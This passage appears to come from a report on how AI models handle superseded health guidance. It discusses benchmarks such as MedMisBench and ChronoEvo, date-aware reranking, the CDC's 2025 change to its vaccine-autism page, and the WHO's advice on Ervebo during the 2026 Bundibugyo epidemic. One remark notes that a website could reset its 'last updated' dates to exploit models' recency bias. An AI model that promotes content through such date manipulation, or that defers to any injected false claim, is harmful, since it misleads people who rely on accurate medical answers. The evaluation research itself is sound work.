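False statements that were never official advice can have a similar effect. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added an invented claim supporting a wrong option to medical questions. On average, 11 model configurations abandoned 51.5 percent of their correct answers. The figure fell to 18.7 percent when the prompt also contained a true statement supporting the correct option and false ones supporting all the others. A model that repeats an old page may therefore be deferring to any text it receives, old or new. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*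 (2026) points out that models can also keep to outdated training knowledge despite a correct document. An outbreak test needs both outdated and current documents, because with only one kind, a model that always follows the document would look either perfect or hopeless.

GPT-4o labeled each free-text reply in the reversals study as current, superseded or unclear. A model from a different family regraded 840 medical replies and agreed with GPT-4o almost entirely (0.93 out of 1, after allowing for chance). Two doctoral students also labeled 200 replies from all four fields. They agreed on only 76 percent, and a third person settled the rest. GPT-4o matched the final labels on 92.5 percent of the replies, and on 96 percent of the 50 medical ones. It labeled 8 of the 31 unclear replies as current, which would make *P* slightly too low, but errors of that size can't explain a jump from 30 to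 66 percent.

A more serious limit is that the documents are single sentences. A real web page surrounds its advice with other text and may carry a banner or a link to a newer version. The test documents lack these clues, so the study may overstate how often a full page would mislead a model.

### The same document at two dates

The old and new documents in that experiment give different advice, so it can't show whether a model takes dates into account. For a cleaner test, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources establish when the old advice stopped applying. They gave each model the same old document, question and two answer options on two dates. The old answer was still right on the earlier date but wrong on the later one.

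If *R* is the share of questions on which the model chooses the old answer, the change in its reliance on the document is

*G* = *R*(document still valid) − *R*(document expired).

A model that switches correctly every time scores 1 on *G*. A model that always trusts the document scores 0, as does one that always ignores it, so *G* has to be read together with *P*.

Some prompts gave only the dates. Others also stated when the advice stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

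| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the new one for 6 of the 50 reversals and Llama-3.1-70B for 7. When the prompt stated the end date in a sentence, Qwen switched for all 50 and Llama for 47. The models picked from fixed options, so these results don't depend on a judge.

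Suppose a model is given the CDC's advice of May 13, 2021 that vaccinated people could stop wearing masks in most places, and a vaccinated person in a county with high transmission asks about shops on July 20 and again on August 1. If the prompt gives only the dates of the advice and the questions, the model can answer both correctly only if it knows that the CDC changed its advice on July 27. If the prompt adds that the May advice applied there until July 26, the model only has to compare two dates. A low score without the end date therefore doesn't show whether the model didn't know when the advice ended or knew and failed to use the fact.

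Experiments on the internals of the two large models also suggest that they make an ordinary comparison of dates. The prompts in each pair differed only in the date of asking. Copying the internal signal at that date from one prompt into the other moved the model's preference strongly toward the answer that fitted the copied date. Copying the signal at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect. Some of the components involved also helped the models compare dates when there was no document and check numbers against a threshold. This part of the study used at most 20 reversals per model.

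During an outbreak, nobody knows how long a new page of guidance will stay current, so someone has to add its end date when the advice changes. The dated answer keys described earlier already record these dates, and a health authority could add them to its archived pages.

*SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for cancer guidelines that checks whether an answer relies on the latest version and requires a quotation from the newer text before it flags a claim as outdated. The benefit of this check was uneven. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers, removing the check raised the share of incorrect patient-facing answers from 5.6 to 26.4 percent. Llama 3.3 gave no incorrect patient-facing answers with or without the check. On questions that mention an outdated standard, where the check should matter most, DeepSeek-R1 made slightly fewer errors without it.

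Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their system misses changes that the new guideline doesn't state explicitly. If an authority replaced the text of a web page during an outbreak without announcing the change, the system would miss it.

### Ranking newer pages first

Another remedy is to sort the search results by date as well as relevance before the model sees them. The reranker, or sorting rule, that Ahmed and colleagues tested gives each document the score

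*s* = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement.

Similarity measures how closely the document's meaning matches the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest, and replacement is 1 if the text includes an explicit statement that one version replaces another. In a collection covering 2015 to 2025, a 2020 page with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. A 2025 page with a similarity of 0.7 scores 0.35 + 0.50 = 0.85 and ranks higher.

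The team tested the rule on medical and legal questions, with one current and two outdated documents for each. When the dates were accurate, the rule reduced the failure rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. For GPT-4o on medical questions, the rate fell from 62 to 53 percent. The smallest gain, for Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, could have been due to chance. More than half the answers still failed in every comparison. These failure rates seem to include questions that the models would have got wrong without documents, so they aren't comparable with *P*.

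Without dates, the rule improved results by at most 4 points, and in one comparison it made them slightly worse. With incorrect dates, it never selected the current document. The federal record that gives the CDC's April 2020 mask page an "updated" date in June 2026 contains the kind of error that would make the rule fail.

Because this rule uses only the year, it would also work poorly for guidance that changes within weeks. The CDC's May and July 2021 mask pages would receive the same recency score. The older page would rank higher if its wording matched the question better, unless the newer one received the extra 0.1 for mentioning the replacement. For use during an outbreak, the rule would need to score pages by exact date.

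A rule based only on age also pushes down old pages that are still correct. When Ouyang and colleagues gave newer documents more weight, the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88 to 50 percent, but the share with a current document also fell, from 87 to 70 percent.

Models tend to favor recent material when they rank passages. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), Fang, Tao and colleagues added invented publication dates to passages and had seven models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, rank them. All seven moved passages with newer dates up the list. When two passages were equally relevant, giving an old date to the one a model had preferred and a new date to the other reversed the model's choice up to a quarter of the time on average. A website could exploit this by resetting a page's "last updated" date after fixing only a typo.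 For official guidance, it seems better to keep an old page in the results until a reliable record shows that another has replaced it.

### When the model has the new guidance

Even when a search retrieves the current guideline, a model may use only part of it. Models also sometimes give old advice that they can recognize as outdated. In the reversals study, Llama-3.1-8B labeled all 87 outdated medical statements "superseded". When a separate prompt told it to follow those statements, it failed on 35 of the 53 questions it had previously answered correctly. The model also labeled 39 of the 87 current statements superseded, however, so it did not distinguish old from current statements very well.

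Zeng and colleagues used a benchmark called ChronoEvo, which contains 1,709 revisions to clinical guideline recommendations, to measure the gap between recognizing a change and applying it. Each model received the old recommendation and supporting excerpts from the new guideline, with the year of each, and had to write the updated recommendation. GPT-5 judged whether the reply reflected the direction of the change, whether it was clinically consistent with the new recommendation, and whether it included every clinically important part of the revision. The table shows five of the 14 models.

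| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% | 20.1 points |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% | 26.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% | 34.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% | 32.3 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% | 37.4 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14 models, still left something out or got something wrong in more than a fifth of its replies. The ranking also depends on the measure. Gemma-3-12B was correct slightly more often than Phi-4 but fully applied far fewer revisions. Larger versions of the same model generally scored higher on all three measures, but the gap between recognition and full application did not clearly shrink.

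A reply can be incomplete without repeating outdated advice. Qwen3-4B did not fully apply 41.5 percent of the revisions, but only 5.9 percent of its replies kept superseded advice. Common errors included missing qualifiers and the wrong strength of recommendation. The prompt may have encouraged omissions by asking for a direct and concise recommendation. The models also saw only excerpts, so they could not reliably supply a condition that the excerpts lacked.

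Qwen3-4B kept outdated material most often when the guideline had changed the strength or certainty of its advice. It did so in 10.7 percent of these replies, compared with 3.0 percent when the guideline had added a recommendation. After adjustment for the length of the texts, their similarity and the years between versions, the odds were 4.4 times as high (95 percent interval 1.8 to 10.5). The rates were nearly as high when the guideline had widened or narrowed the group of patients it covered. Part of the difference is to be expected, since a newly added recommendation has little old advice to retain. But a model could also mix old and new advice, for example by giving the new two-year interval from the mammogram guidance described earlier while still calling screening a personal choice.

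Replacements, the category closest to guidance reversals, account for only 73 of the 1,709 revisions. Qwen3-4B recognized 94.5 percent of them and fully applied 41.1 percent, the lowest full-application rate for any type of revision. However, the overall variation between types could have been due to chance, and all the results by type come from this one small model.

A stronger prompt helped a little. When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to put the updated evidence ahead of conflicting old guidance, the share of replies with outdated content fell from 5.9 to 4.3 percent and clinical correctness rose from 80.2 to 82.6 percent. The share that fully applied the updated evidence rose only from 58.5 to 59.3 percent. This fits the idea that reliance on the old guidance did not cause most of the incomplete replies.

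Two physicians checked 300 of the replies without seeing GPT-5's grades and settled their disagreements by discussion. GPT-5's grades matched their final verdicts on recognition in 99.0 percent of cases, on correctness in 89.7 percent and on full application in 85.3 percent. GPT-5 credited 57.3 percent of the replies with full application, while the physicians credited 52.0 percent. Completeness and correctness need separate marks, because of the 144 replies the physicians considered incomplete, 61 were clinically wrong and 83 were still acceptable.

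When a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, regraded all of Qwen3-4B's replies, the gap between recognition and full application was almost the same, at 31.4 points instead of 32.3. But GPT-5, the original judge, had also extracted the revisions from the guidelines and verified them, so a misreading at that stage could affect the grades. The three highest-scoring models also come from the same company as the judge, which may have raised their scores. The physicians specialized in orthopedic and cardiac surgery, while the guidelines covered many other fields.

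ChronoEvo doesn't test whether a model can find the right guideline or work out which version applies on a given day. Like the memory tests, it uses carefully edited professional guidelines. Outbreak advice may appear in a press statement before the full guidance is published, and different pages may disagree for a few days. Models could do worse under those conditions. They could also do better with a simple public instruction, which has fewer qualifiers for a model to omit than a cancer protocol.

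### Three marks for one reply

An outbreak test can use ChronoEvo's three measures. Suppose a vaccinated person in a county with high transmission asks on August 1, 2021, whether to wear a mask in a shop, and the model receives both the CDC's May advice and its July 27 update. The table lists grades for four possible replies.

| Reply | Noticed the change | Correct | Fully applied |
|---|---|---|---|
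| "No. Vaccinated people can stop wearing masks." | No | No | No |
| "Yes. The CDC now tells vaccinated people to wear masks everywhere, even outdoors." | Yes | No | No |
| "Yes, wear a mask in the shop." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Yes. The CDC now advises masks in indoor public places where transmission is substantial or high, as in your county." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If each reply received only a right-or-wrong mark, the first two would both be marked wrong, even though the first repeats the superseded advice and the second exaggerates the new advice. A separate flag for superseded advice would catch replies that mix the two versions, such as one that recommends a mask and then adds that vaccinated people don't need one.

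The third reply is enough for today's shopping trip, but it leaves out the condition about local transmission, so the person wouldn't know that the answer could change if cases fell. Whether the reply should lose a mark for this depends on the purpose of the test. Graders should list the details they require before they see any replies, because otherwise they could end up rating replies "fully applied" just for being longer.

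A model can also easily earn the first mark by accident, because one that always recommends masks would appear to have noticed the change. Asking about a date before the change, as in the memory tests, would expose this, provided that the model receives only the May advice for that question.

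## US vaccine pages, 2025 to 2026: when the health department and medical societies disagree

Tests that give the model documents usually treat the newest official page as the right answer. This works as long as official guidance matches the evidence. The CDC's guidance on vaccines and autism stopped matching it on November 19, 2025, when the agency rewrote its page although the evidence had hardly changed.

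### What the CDC changed

The CDC had long told readers that studies show "no link" between vaccines and autism, according to National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025). In the new text, the CDC called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link.

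The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk because of a promise to Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a physician, according to FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*. Cassidy had backed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime opponent of vaccines, for health secretary only after Kennedy promised to leave such statements in place. Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for Kennedy's department, which oversees the CDC, called the new text "a common-sense update" in line with "gold standard science". Former CDC leaders and current officials told reporters that the agency's career staff had no part in the change.

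The American Academy of Pediatrics replied that more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, conducted in seven countries and covering over 5.6 million people, had found no link between vaccines and autism. In Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties*, Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, said the change to the CDC website could discourage vaccination.

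Many people who ask about this are unsure rather than convinced. In an April 2025 poll described in KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025), 63 percent of US adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is proven to cause autism. Fewer than 5 percent called it "definitely true", and most chose "probably true" or "probably false".

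### What the studies can rule out

No study can prove that a vaccine never causes autism in any child, as the pediatrician Paul Offit told FactCheck.org, and the CDC's argument starts from this fact. But studies can limit how large an effect could be. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children in a cohort of 657,461 born in Denmark. The hazard ratio for autism after MMR was 0.93, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02, so an increase of more than about 2 percent would be hard to reconcile with the data. As with hydroxychloroquine, adding an effect size gives graders a claim they can mark, such as "MMR raises the risk of autism by at least 10 percent," which is false.

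The CDC objected that the MMR evidence is observational. This is true, because withholding a proven vaccine from half the children in a trial would be unethical. Hidden differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated children could therefore affect the results, but a difference large enough to hide a real effect would have to recur in many countries.

Its complaint about seven other infant vaccines, including those against hepatitis B and polio, is partly right. Researchers have tested most of them for a link to autism, but not always one at a time. They have mostly tested suspected causes, such as the mercury-based preservative thimerosal, the aluminum that makes some vaccines work better, or the number of vaccines given. A careful answer key should therefore be firmest about MMR.

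The CDC's case on aluminum is weak. It cited a 2014 study that compared autism trends with the amount of aluminum in the childhood schedule, a design that can't connect any child's vaccines with that child's diagnosis. In July 2025, Hviid's team published a study that made this connection for more than 1.2 million Danish children and found no association. The CDC instead picked out two figures from that study's supplement. According to the journal's editor, the secondary analyses included over 540 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 27 of these would look significant by chance if aluminum had no effect.

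Kennedy promised to find the causes of autism himself. In *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in August that his research had passed its deadline without producing evidence against vaccines. The evidence on vaccines and autism was therefore much the same in summer 2026 as before the CDC changed its page.

### How two models swap marks

Before the change, GPT-4 answered a question about vaccines and autism by writing that there is "no credible scientific evidence" of a link, according to Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information*. The table compares a similar reply with a more doubtful one, using two answer keys.

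| Reply to "Do vaccines cause autism?" | CDC page as key, Nov 18, 2025 | CDC page as key, Nov 20, 2025 | Studies as key, both dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No. Large studies have found no link." | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| "Nobody knows. Studies haven't ruled it out." | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, five of them based on this page, and two models do equally well on the other 95. On those five, one model follows the studies and the other gives the new page's answers. The first model leads by five points on Tuesday, under the old page, and trails by five on Thursday, under the new one, although neither model has changed. A grader who relied only on the page would correctly report that the first model now trails, but retraining it on the new page would make it less accurate.

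The page can also produce two different answer keys, "no" if someone copies the heading and "not ruled out" if they copy the first paragraph. Software that splits pages into passages could retrieve the heading or the paragraph alone, and might drop the footnote that explains the conflict.

Some common safeguards work badly here. Ranking recent pages first would make errors more likely on this question, because the newest document could lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Consumer Reports advises people to tell a chatbot to rely only on major medical institutions, government websites and reputable journals. This is good advice for most questions, but here those sources contradict one another. A judge model might also grade answers by what it learned in training instead of by the new answer key.

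### A vaccine schedule that changed back

On January 5, 2026, the CDC also cut the number of vaccines it recommended for every child. Kennedy's department presented the new schedule as matching Denmark's. Geigner (2026), in *Trump Attempts To EO America Into Mimicking Denmark’s Vaccination Schedules*, objected that Denmark has universal free health care and sees fewer serious outcomes from the diseases it doesn't vaccinate against.

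On March 16, District Judge Brian Murphy blocked the January cut. He also set aside votes by the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, including votes to weaken the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns and on COVID-19 shots. Kennedy had replaced all 17 committee members, and Murphy barred 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the administration appealed only the ruling on the appointees. At a hearing on October 6, some of the appeals judges doubted that Murphy had justified that part of his order. A successful appeal would let the appointees return but would not by itself revive the January schedule.

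On August 10, President Trump signed an order that recommends fewer vaccines for most children and asks parents and doctors to space them out, as Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reported. A week later, officials were still working on how to carry it out. In September, a federal judge in California let a group of states go ahead with their own challenge to the cuts, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*.

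The CDC stopped recommending several vaccines for all children, including rotavirus vaccine, which protects babies against a severe form of diarrhea. The table gives the answer on four dates for a healthy baby of the right age.

| Question date | CDC recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 1, 2025 | Vaccinate all infants | Long-standing schedule |
| Feb 1, 2026 | Parents decide with a doctor | January 5 schedule |
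| Apr 1, 2026 | Vaccinate all infants | Court order of March 16 |
| Aug 17, 2026 | Vaccinate all infants, but a change may follow | Court order still in force, Trump's order not yet carried out |

The January cut was in effect for 70 days before a court ruling blocked it. A model whose training data ended in 2025 would be wrong in February and right again in April without learning anything, so a single question in April can't distinguish it from a model that knows about the ruling. The evaluator also has to ask what the guidance was in February. The source column of the answer key has to allow for court orders, because a model that searched only for CDC announcements might find the cut and miss the ruling.

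In August, the president's advice differed from the CDC schedule in force, so naming the authority mattered more than usual. "The government recommends fewer vaccines" could correctly describe Trump's order but misstate the schedule.

### Measles during the dispute

All this happened while measles was spreading. The United States had more than 2,000 confirmed cases in 2025, the most since 1992. The largest outbreak counted by that summer, in Texas, had 762 cases, and two children died. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania had passed 1,000 cases for the year by early October 2026, more than any other state.

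The Texas outbreak ended in August 2025, three months before the CDC changed its autism page, so the change can't have caused the outbreak. The new page may have discouraged some parents from vaccinating since then, but case counts alone can't show that. In KFF's poll, parents who endorsed false claims about vaccines were twice as likely to delay or skip vaccines as parents who rejected the claims. This is a correlation, and reluctance to vaccinate could make parents more receptive to the claims.

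The CDC changed what it told parents about autism but kept MMR on the list of vaccines recommended for every child when it cut that list in January. An answer key with one entry for "the CDC's position on MMR" would hide this difference. A parent who read only the autism page might not learn that the agency still recommended two doses.

### A chatbot limited to official sources

On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that Joe Gebbia, who led the chatbot's development, said his team had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. The same day, Kennedy told a summit that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

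In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a physician and CBS News medical correspondent, describes asking the chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other health subjects. She found that it got some answers right and some wrong, and pointed out that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. This creates a problem on autism, because a reply that repeated the CDC's new text would keep the site's promise but mislead a parent, while the accurate reply that "large studies have found no link" would contradict the CDC's page.

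But official sources also include government archives and databases, which hold years of research and statistics that the current leadership did not write. The US government's new chatbot drew on them in its early answers on other subjects. On September 29 it replied that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election, contrary to Trump's claims. A day later it declined to answer the same question, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It still contradicted Trump's claim about record inflation. It was unclear whether officials had changed its settings. In a general statement, the White House promised that the site would "continue to be updated" with accurate federal information.

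Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that some users got answers to political questions while others got refusals. A single run of Gounder's 37 health questions could miss similar variation. Anyone repeating the test should ask each question several times, from different accounts or browsers, and save every reply with its time and the pages it cites.

Ross reports a more informal test from the University of Pennsylvania, with questions that a hesitant parent might ask ChatGPT. In October 2026, ChatGPT recommended the measles vaccine and said the best evidence shows that the vaccine does not cause autism. It also cited the CDC's two-dose schedule, with doses at 12 to 15 months and at 4 to 6 years. Its answers therefore followed the agency's schedule but not its new claim about autism. That distinction would be sensible if it was deliberate, but the published questions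 don't ask what the CDC's autism page says, so they can't show whether ChatGPT had information about the page's change.

ChatGPT made a different kind of error in the same test. When asked for key papers on the health risks of MMR, it said it would separate real adverse effects from retracted findings, but then listed no papers. MMR has documented side effects, including rare fever-related seizures, so a good reply would have named studies of them. Graders would have missed this omission if their rubric rewarded only resistance to vaccine skepticism.

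Two other recent assessments are less useful here. HealthDay's *chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) describes an audit in which experts judged 49.6 percent of replies from five chatbots problematic, but the researchers collected the replies in February 2025, before the page changed. A *Lancet* study from January 2026 found that even the most reliable chatbot tested accepted more than 10 percent of fabricated medical claims, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That result is weak evidence of how chatbots treat a real government page, which there is more reason to trust.

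### Choosing an authority for the key

An answer key based on one authority is the easiest to check because anyone can compare it with an archived page. The evaluator also doesn't have to settle scientific disputes. Unlike a benchmark's writers, a public agency is accountable to elected officials and courts. When an answer gives instructions, the official position can matter in itself, since it may affect insurance coverage or what a clinic will offer. But a small group of officials can change the key without new evidence. Dropping the CDC altogether would still be an overreaction. Maureen Durkin, an autism researcher at the University of Wisconsin, said in *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims* (The Transmitter, 2025) that most of the agency's other information on autism was still accurate and helpful.

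Using several authorities makes an outlier easy to spot. *Top marks for AI in tackling vaccine myths* (Finnegan, 2025) describes how researchers led by the University of Sassari used one such authority, the WHO, when they tested ChatGPT on its list of 11 vaccine myths. In December 2025 the WHO's vaccine safety committee reviewed 31 recent studies and reaffirmed that vaccines do not cause autism. An answer key that compared this finding with the CDC's position would have flagged the autism question for review.

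But a majority of authorities can be wrong, and the WHO lagged behind the evidence on airborne spread. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, points out that other countries use US guidance as a reference point, so agencies that give the same advice may not have reached it independently. A majority vote also makes little sense for vaccine schedules, because Denmark and the United States can have good reasons to recommend different vaccines.

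Systematic reviews avoid much of this because reviewers search for all the relevant studies by a stated method, and a change of government doesn't alter the review. In a 2021 Cochrane review, Carlo Di Pietrantonj and colleagues combined two studies with almost 1.2 million children and estimated a risk ratio for autism after MMR of 0.93, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.01. They rated the certainty as moderate. The CDC acknowledges on its new page that other reviews rated the evidence against a link as high in strength. GRADE's standard wording is "probably does not" for a moderate rating and "does not" for a high one, so a grader who relied on one review could take marks off a reply that another review supports. Reviews also come late in an outbreak and can't establish what the CDC recommends today.

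An expert panel can answer almost any question within days, including those that no review covers. Its weakness is that people can dispute the choice of members, as they have with the CDC's own advisory committee. Federal law requires such committees to be balanced, and Murphy found that Kennedy had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. Kennedy had removed the previous experts because he distrusted them. A benchmark's panel would face the same accusations from both sides, with no court to decide between them. Publishing the members' qualifications, conflicts of interest and individual votes would help, but it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks the whole profession is biased.

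The most serious worry about using any answer key other than the official page is that evaluators substitute their own judgment for a public body's. A company that grades its model this way is in effect deciding when its users should disbelieve their government. Even if it is right about autism, it may be wrong the next time. And an evaluator who overrules agencies only when scientists dislike the agencies' leaders is acting on politics rather than following a method.

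The worry is weaker if evaluators adopt a rule before they know which side it will favor. A reasonable rule is to check instructions against the named authority's guidance in force on the question date and factual claims against the best recent systematic review, using a panel only where no review exists. Checking claims against studies counted against the WHO on airborne spread, but it would also protect an unpopular agency if its critics went beyond the evidence. Evaluators still have to judge which review is best, so they should name it in the answer key and let others object.

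### A reference answer in two parts

The disagreement is easier to handle if the key stores the agency's position and the findings of the studies separately. For "Do vaccines cause autism?", asked in the United States on December 1, 2025, the entry could read:

- **Agency:** Since November 19, 2025, the CDC's page has called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim". It has not concluded that vaccines cause autism. It still recommends MMR for children.
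- **Studies:** Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. The evidence is strongest for MMR. Researchers have not tested every infant vaccine separately.

Each part has its own validity interval. The agency part expires when the CDC edits the page, and the studies part expires when a new review or major study changes the conclusion. Here is how four replies would score.

| Reply on Dec 1, 2025 | Agency's position | Studies |
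|---|---|---|
| "No. Large studies have found no link." | Not given | Correct |
| "No. The CDC and the studies agree that there's no link." | Superseded | Correct |
| "The CDC says a link hasn't been ruled out, so vaccines probably cause autism." | Correct | Wrong |
| "No. Large studies have found no link. The CDC's page now disputes this, but it cites no good evidence of one." | Correct | Correct |

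The second reply shows lag because the model missed a change at the CDC, but it describes the research correctly. The third reply reports the page accurately but then goes well beyond it by treating "not ruled out" as "probable".

Whether the first reply should lose marks depends on what the parent asked. If the parent asks only about autism, the reply is complete, so it seems fair to leave the agency mark blank. If the parent asks "What does the CDC say about vaccines and autism?", the same reply doesn't answer the question. A parent who mentions reading the CDC's page also needs to know why it differs from what a pediatrician will tell them.

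A two-part reply could make the two positions look equally well supported. "The CDC says one thing and doctors say another" doesn't tell the parent what the studies found, so it should get no mark for the studies. The reply should also begin by answering the parent's question. KFF's monitoring of social media suggests that people often present changed guidance as proof that earlier statements were lies. Explaining that the page changed but the research did not might counter that impression, though someone would have to test the wording on parents.

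Graders should also keep the two marks separate. If each were worth half a point, the second and third replies in the table would tie, and a model that frightened parents away from a vaccine would get the same score as one that had missed a website update.

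## The 2026 Bundibugyo epidemic: a test run while guidance moves

In the Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, evidence about one vaccine has grown since May 2026, but the WHO's advice on using it has barely changed. This is nearly the reverse of what happened with the CDC's autism page, where the agency changed its guidance without a change in the evidence.

As of December 2, Congo had reported 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 confirmed deaths, according to the WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). That is more than twice the 5,794 cases the WHO had counted by August 26. Bundibugyo virus had caused only two known outbreaks before this one, in Uganda in 2007 and in Congo in 2012. No regulator has approved a vaccine against it. Merck's vaccine Ervebo is licensed against a related virus, Ebola virus (formerly Zaire), which caused the West African epidemic.

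Nobody knows yet whether Ervebo also protects people against Bundibugyo virus, and a trial is under way to find out. An evaluator who starts testing models now can decide what would count as an answer before anyone has seen the result, which is no longer possible with the COVID-19 claims.

### What the WHO has advised about Ervebo

On May 28, 13 days after Congo declared the outbreak, the WHO (2026) advised against using Ervebo in the response except in controlled research. It described the evidence for cross-protection (protection by a vaccine made for a different virus) as very limited and inconsistent. BIGG-REC, a database of guideline recommendations, lists the certainty of that evidence as "very low". It also records the concern that Ervebo could give people a false sense of security and lead them to neglect precautions known to work.

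The direct evidence at that point came from two small macaque studies, which *Antibodies Cross-Reactive with Bundibugyo Virus in Ferrets Vaccinated with Ebola Virus Vaccine* (Wight, Schulz and Banadyga, 2026) summarizes. In the first, from 2011, the vaccine protected three of four animals exposed to Bundibugyo virus. In the second, from 2013, a blend of that vaccine and a similar one against Sudan virus protected only one of three, although giving the two in sequence protected all three. With so few animals, the results may not conflict. The 95 percent interval for the protection rate runs from 19 to 99 percent for three out of four, and from 1 to 91 percent for one out of three. Some macaques also survive Bundibugyo virus without a vaccine.

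Antibody studies were more consistent but harder to interpret. Wight and colleagues found that vaccinated ferrets had antibody levels about 3.4 times lower against Bundibugyo virus than against Ebola virus. CIDRAP's *Existing vaccines induce antibody response against the Ebola virus* reported that in samples from 179 vaccinated West Africans, the response three months after one dose of Ervebo was about eight times lower. In a June review, Filovirus CORC (2026), a research consortium on this family of viruses, put the difference at about tenfold or more. The consortium also noted that no one has established what antibody level protects a person, so a grader can't use these ratios to judge how likely the vaccine is to work.

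On July 31 the WHO's advisory group on vaccine candidates reviewed new results, including studies that exposed vaccinated macaques and ferrets to the virus. The WHO (2026) published the group's recommendation to put Ervebo into a Phase 3 trial, the stage that measures whether a vaccine works, without a Phase 2 study first. All but one member agreed, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *WHO calls for Phase III Ervebo vaccine trial amid Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak*. The group noted that some of the research had not been peer reviewed and some studies had used a laboratory version of the vaccine. It warned that Ervebo might do little to prevent illness or spread even if it prevented deaths.

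The WHO issued new guidance on August 31 (WHO, 2026). The agency now acknowledged findings that "suggest possible cross-protection", but still judged the evidence insufficient to show meaningful protection in people. It recommended using Ervebo only within research protocols and called for a randomized trial of ring vaccination, in which teams vaccinate the contacts of confirmed patients.

That trial, called Tumaini, gave its first dose in Bunia on October 26, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). On November 30 it added a vaccine from the University of Oxford, the first designed for Bundibugyo virus to enter an efficacy trial. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) still described Ervebo as under evaluation that day. CEPI, which funds the trial, expects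 a third vaccine, from Moderna, to join soon. The result may take a while because Tumaini recruits contacts, and responders have recently followed up only 79 to 84 percent of contacts each week.

The WHO issued its latest recommendations in late November. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reports that the WHO called for faster trials of vaccines and treatments and kept the epidemic classified as an international emergency. It mentions no change to the advice on Ervebo.

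### What changed and what stayed the same

The table separates the advice on Ervebo from the WHO's account of the evidence.

| Date | Advice on Ervebo | Evidence that it protects people against Bundibugyo virus |
|---|---|---|
| May 28 | Use only in controlled research | Very limited and inconsistent |
| July 31 (advisory group) | Test it in a Phase 3 trial | New animal results suggest possible protection |
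| August 31 | Use only in research protocols | Possible protection, still insufficient |
| November 25 | Speed up vaccine trials | No efficacy result reported |

The instruction in the first and third rows is practically the same. The WHO worded it as a prohibition with an exception for research in May, and as a permission limited to research in August. Filovirus CORC noted in June that the May guidance did not rule out a trial.

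News reports could easily lead a model to a different conclusion. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission clock* describes the July recommendation as "reversing" the advisory group's position from May. The group had changed its mind about which vaccine to test first, but a model would be wrong to conclude that the WHO had reversed its guidance on using Ervebo. In September, Peoples Gazette (2026) reported that the WHO was "now limiting" Ervebo to research, which suggests a new restriction. A model could therefore report that the WHO had loosened or tightened its advice, depending on which page its search found.

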